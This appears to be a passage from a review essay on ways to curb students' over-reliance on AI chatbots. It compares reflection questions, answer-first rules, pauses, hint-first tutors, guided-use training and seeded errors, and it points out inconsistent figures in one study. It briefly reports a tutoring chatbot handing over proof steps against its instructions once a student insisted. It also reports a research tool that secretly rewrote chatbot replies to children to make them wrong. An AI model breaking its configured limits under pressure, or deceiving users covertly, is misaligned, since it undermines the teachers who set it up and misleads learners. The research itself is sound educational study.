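Students who received the prompts covered 4.9 topics on average, compared with 2.6 for those without prompts, and 80% pursued an idea through follow-up questions, compared with 50%. They also opened slightly more sources, but chance could explain that difference. Six of the 20 students without prompts stopped within ten minutes, compared with one of the 20 who had them.

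The students rated the prompt about missing perspectives as the most helpful. Some ignored prompts that arrived while they were writing, and one, when prompted for a summary, asked Perplexity to write it. The study did not measure whether students accepted false statements, which they could do even if they explored several topics.

### Three questions after consulting ChatGPT

A larger experiment did measure whether students accepted wrong answers. For *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, published in September 2026, Shaowei Ren recruited undergraduates at Anhui University of Science and Technology in China and analysed results from 342 of them. The students answered 24 questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of claims. Each had four options, one of them right.

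One group worked alone. The other two gave a first answer, discussed the question with ChatGPT in up to three turns and then gave a final answer. Before finalising it, one of these groups also answered three questions:

1. What reason do I have for my answer, apart from the AI's advice?
2. Which part of the AI's explanation rests on evidence and not just on fluent writing?
3. What would make me reject the recommendation?

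The questions are well chosen. To answer the first, the physics student has to go back to her own method, and for the second she has to go back to the graph. For the third, she has to say in advance what would count against an answer of 51 metres. Answering all three added about 18 seconds to each item in the set, or seven minutes in total.

Ren reports that students with the reflection questions accepted 39.7% of wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for those who used ChatGPT without them. The students with the questions also seemed more aware of their reliance, as their ratings of how much ChatGPT had influenced each answer correlated more strongly with whether they had followed it (0.51, compared with 0.24).

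But the published figures cannot all be right. Ren defines reliance as the share of *all* questions on which the student's final answer matched ChatGPT's, which was 59% in the group without reflection. ChatGPT was right 66.3% of the time, so it gave 33.7 wrong answers per 100 questions. Students followed 62.4% of those, or 21, which leaves 38 questions on which they followed a right answer. Even if they solved all 12.7 questions on which they rejected a wrong answer, they could have got only about 51% right, but Ren reports 72.4%.

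| | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's advice was right | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Final answers that matched the advice | 59% | 47% |
| Wrong advice followed | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Right advice followed, as these figures imply | 57% | 51% |
| Highest possible final accuracy | 51% | 54% |
| Reported final accuracy | 72.4% | 75.1% |

Gaps of more than 20 points are too large to be explained by rounding. If the reported accuracy and the other figures are correct, students followed at most 30% of wrong advice without reflection and at most 7% with it.

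A second oddity may point to the cause. Ren reports that students changed their answer to ChatGPT's on 58.6% of questions without reflection and 46.8% with it, which are almost exactly the figures for overall reliance. By Ren's definitions, the two sets of figures could be this close only if students almost never kept an answer that already matched ChatGPT's. But students working alone and ChatGPT were each right about two thirds of the time, so their answers must often have matched. Perhaps the reliance figures count only questions on which the student and ChatGPT initially disagreed. True reliance would then be higher, and the reported accuracy might be possible.

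That is a guess, and the paper's definitions do not support it. The published figures are inconsistent and do not establish how much the questions reduced over-reliance. They also do not settle whether students rejected correct advice more often, though Ren says they did not. The finding on awareness is in doubt too, because it depends on the same measure of reliance.

### Showing people how they use the AI

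Software can describe what a person has just done instead of asking them questions. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested this on UK adults practising fractions with an AI assistant. After each problem, some of them read a short message about how much of the work they had given to the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice next time. The message did not tell them to ask for less help.

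People who received these messages asked for the complete answer on roughly 12% of problems, compared with 17% for people who didn't. About as many people in both groups asked at least once, but those who received the messages were less likely to keep asking. After asking for one answer, they asked for the next one too 56% of the time, compared with 70% in the other group. A reward scheme that gave fewer points for more help had no clear effect on requests for complete answers.

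People who had received the messages averaged about 65% on a test without AI immediately afterwards, compared with 60% for the other AI users and 65% for a group that had practised without AI. The improvement over the other AI users was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction. The messages did not clearly improve people's judgment of their own knowledge, and the researchers did not test how people responded to wrong advice.

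### Answering before asking

An answer-first rule requires the student to write down her answer and her confidence in it before opening the chatbot. If the chatbot's answer differs from hers, she finds the step where the two solutions diverge before choosing one. In the cart problem, she then has 48 to compare with 51 and a reason to look at the graph again.

The rule works only if the student has time to follow it. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness and asked them to write a reasoned decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot only in the first third of that time, only in the last third, throughout, or not at all.

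With 30 minutes, people who began by working alone wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had the chatbot from the start. With only 10 minutes, they wrote worse essays. The groups barely differed in how they rated their own critical thinking. A teacher who adds an answer-first rule to an assignment should therefore allow more time for it. The essays had no single right answer, so the experiment did not show whether working alone first helps people reject wrong advice.

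Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied 153 undergraduates in a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University. The students had two AI tools. One gave feedback only after they had submitted their own proof, while the other was a chatbot they could ask anything. The researchers randomly assigned students to get both tools earlier or later in the course.

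Students with early access scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On the next exam, which they took without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, though chance could explain that difference. Later, when everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the following exam. Requests for feedback on a proof were not associated with lower scores.

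Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. Their experiment cannot show that the attempt-first tool was better, because students chose which tool to use. The researchers adjusted for earlier marks and confidence, but a student who was falling behind that month might still have both sent more messages and done worse in the exam.

An answer-first rule also lets software offer help that students would not request. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) argues for tutors that require an attempt and step in after each error. In a trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. The proposal is sensible, but that figure shows only a need for it and doesn't show whether it would work.

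The rule may also make a student who has committed to a wrong answer more reluctant to give it up when the chatbot is right. And she can get around the rule by typing any number to open the chat.

### A forced pause

A pause is easier to enforce. The student sends her question, the platform holds back the reply for perhaps 30 seconds, and she uses the time to form her own answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested a wait for this purpose. Over 20 questions, the pauses would add ten minutes.

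But nothing makes her spend that time thinking, and she may misread the delay. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 online participants used a chatbot for writing and advice tasks, with replies starting after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not change how they worked with the chatbot. But people who waited longer rated its replies as more thoughtful and more useful than people who waited 2 seconds did, and many participants took a delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

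A pause on its own could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing. It would be safer to tell students on the screen that the delay is deliberate and to give them something to do while they wait, such as estimating the distance from the graph, which would turn the pause into an answer-first rule.

### Hints before answers

A hint-first system answers a student's first request with a question or a pointer and her second with one step. It gives the full solution only after she has tried that step. The aim is for her to do enough of the work herself to learn from it. In the Turkish high-school experiment, a tutor with safeguards like these largely prevented the harm that ordinary ChatGPT did to later exam results.

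The system has to follow its instructions. Chen and colleagues instructed their chatbot not to give final answers or complete proof steps. In one conversation, a student replied to its guiding question with "I don't know, tell me", and the chatbot supplied the step. The student then wrote "Tell me the answer", and the chatbot supplied the next step.

Students may stop using a stricter chatbot. *Relying on LLMs* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that students often get round ChatGPT's study mode, which favours guiding questions, by switching back to the standard mode. Withholding answers can also discourage weaker students, according to research cited in *Designing Against Deskilling*. The assistant in that paper's experiment gave guidance by default but supplied a full answer to anyone who explicitly asked. Among people who used it without feedback or rewards,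 fewer than 40% ever asked for one, and the group's later test scores were not significantly lower than those of people who had practised without AI.

Hints can be wrong too. In Chen and colleagues' study, a student asked the chatbot why their method for counting five-card hands with exactly two jacks had failed. The chatbot suggested that the method counted some hands more than once, when it actually left some out. Such a mistake may be harder to catch than a wrong final answer, because the student has no number to compare with their own.

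### Guided chatbot use in a statistics course

Teachers who cannot change the software can give students rules for using it. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, tried this in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. One group of engineering undergraduates practised without a chatbot, a second used one freely, and a third used the same chatbot after training, with weekly reminders. The training told the third group to:

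- ask for reasoning before answers;
- ask for explanations of concepts;
- request hints one step at a time;
- practise actively and test their own recall;
- verify what the chatbot wrote;
- use it honestly, and never during a quiz or exam.

The researchers read the chats and counted how many of the six rules each student followed. Students with the training followed 3.2 on average, compared with 2.4 for students without it. Signs that students checked the chatbot's answers remained uncommon, so the training seems to have changed how they asked for help more than whether they verified it.

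For the analysis of scores, Amanlou and colleagues regrouped students by behavior. They moved two trained students whose chats looked unguided into the untrained group, and two untrained students whose chats looked guided into the trained group. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a student who uses a chatbot well without training may also be a better student. The researchers had also balanced the original groups by hand, using scores from the first week, rather than assigning students at random.

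In the last of the three later quizzes, which students took without help, the guided group averaged 73%, compared with 57% for the unrestricted group and 50% for the group without a chatbot. The evidence for a difference was borderline. The final exam two weeks later showed a similar pattern (70%, 56% and 56%), but with only 37 students in the analysis, chance could explain it.

Students also rated their understanding, and the researchers compared these ratings with their scores. A positive number in the table means that students overrated themselves:

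| Self-rating minus score, in points | No chatbot | Unrestricted | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 2 | −7.0 | −15.2 | −7.3 |
| Topic 3 | +2.2 | −4.9 | −6.6 |
| Topic 4 | +17.4 | −14.4 | −1.0 |
| Final exam | +7.7 | −8.3 | +4.0 |

The guided group did best on Topic 4 and the final exam but worst on Topic 3. An average near zero can also result when students overrate and underrate themselves by equal amounts. Of the guided group's individual ratings, 43% were within ten points of the score, compared with 39% for the unrestricted group. Amanlou and colleagues reasonably call these results exploratory. Students with unrestricted access tended to underrate themselves, whereas teachers might fear the opposite.

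The course is mainly evidence that a short training with reminders can change what students ask the chatbot for. It did not test whether students accepted wrong answers from it.

### Practice on seeded errors

Ordinary use gives a student little practice in catching errors. If her chatbot is right 95% of the time and she asks 20 questions a week, she sees about one error a week, and often nobody tells her about it. A platform could plant four more errors each week, bringing the total to about five, and tell her immediately whether she had caught the planted ones.

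The teacher tells students that some replies in the exercise contain deliberate mistakes. The student accepts each reply or points to the error. The platform then shows her whether she was right and, if she missed an error, where it was. Correct replies need feedback too, because otherwise she can succeed by rejecting everything.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether prompts or rules at the moment of use help students judge a chatbot's answers. The closest evidence comes from adults and is mixed. Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and feedback helped, while He and colleagues' four-question tutorial brought no clear overall improvement.

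*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes software that put errors into chatbots' replies while children tested chatbots they had set up. A second AI model graded each child's set-up for clarity, specific constraints and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the reply to make it wrong but still fluent. The children could not turn this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it.

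The researchers built the feature to study how children respond to errors, so it is not evidence that the practice helps. It could also mislead children into thinking that good instructions prevent errors. The planted errors stopped once a child's instructions were good enough, but a real chatbot can misread a graph even when the request is well written.

The main risk of planting errors is that students learn them. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, misleading explanations made novice medical students' diagnoses less accurate, so a missed error needs correcting before the student moves on. Preparing believable errors also takes teachers time, though a chatbot can draft them.

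### What happens when the prompts stop

None of these studies removed the prompts and then tested whether students still caught a chatbot's wrong answers. Ren's students answered the reflection questions every time. Singh and colleagues' study ended with the search session. The delayed exam in Tehran measured knowledge of statistics, and the test in *Designing Against Deskilling* came right after practice.

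Some of the benefit may fade. A student who checks answers because of an on-screen prompt may stop when the prompt is removed. After practice with seeded errors, she will encounter errors less often and have less reason to look for them. Prompts may also lose their effect while still in place, once she finds a stock reply that gets her past them.

A term-long trial could randomly assign students to three versions of a homework platform. The first would show no reflection questions, the second would show them throughout, and the third would show them on every problem for four weeks, then on every third problem, then not at all. A month later, all the students would judge right and wrong chatbot answers without prompts. If the third group did better than the first, students would have formed a lasting habit from the questions. If neither prompted group did better than the first, but the second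 had caught more errors while the questions were on the screen, the questions would work only as a permanent part of the platform. They could still be useful for homework, but they would not help students who use chatbots on their own phones.

### Options for a teacher

| Option | Most relevant evidence | Cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before asking | Zhi and colleagues: working alone first led to better essays with enough time and worse ones without it | Several minutes on a hard problem | First answers are blank or random, or students cling to wrong ones |
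| Forced pause | Buçinca and colleagues: less over-reliance among adults across three forcing designs, one of them a wait | About 30 seconds per question, and perhaps more trust in the reply | Students switch to another window while they wait |
| Reflection questions | Singh and colleagues: students who received prompts explored more topics than students who did not. Ren's figures on wrong answers are inconsistent | About 18 seconds per question in Ren's experiment | Students repeat a stock reply or have the chatbot write one |
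| Messages about AI use | *Designing Against Deskilling*: adults requested fewer complete answers | A short message to read after each problem | Requests for full answers fall at first, then return |
| Hints before answers | Bastani and colleagues: safeguards largely prevented harm to exam results | Slower homework, and frustration for students who can't use the hint | Students press for the answer or switch to another chatbot |
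| Rules for guided use | Amanlou and colleagues: students asked for help differently, with uncertain gains in quizzes | A training session and weekly reminders | Students ask for explanations but still don't check them |
| Seeded errors with feedback | No direct test on students using a chatbot | Preparation, and the risk that students learn the error | Students reject more right answers, or catch only the kinds of error they practised |

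For a problem like the cart, an answer-first rule is the easiest place to start, because the teacher wanted the student to attempt the problem anyway. For a factual question the student can't answer alone, a first guess adds little, and it would be better to ask her what evidence would settle it. Whichever option a teacher chooses, an occasional short exercise with both right and wrong replies will show whether students are catching more errors or just accepting fewer replies.
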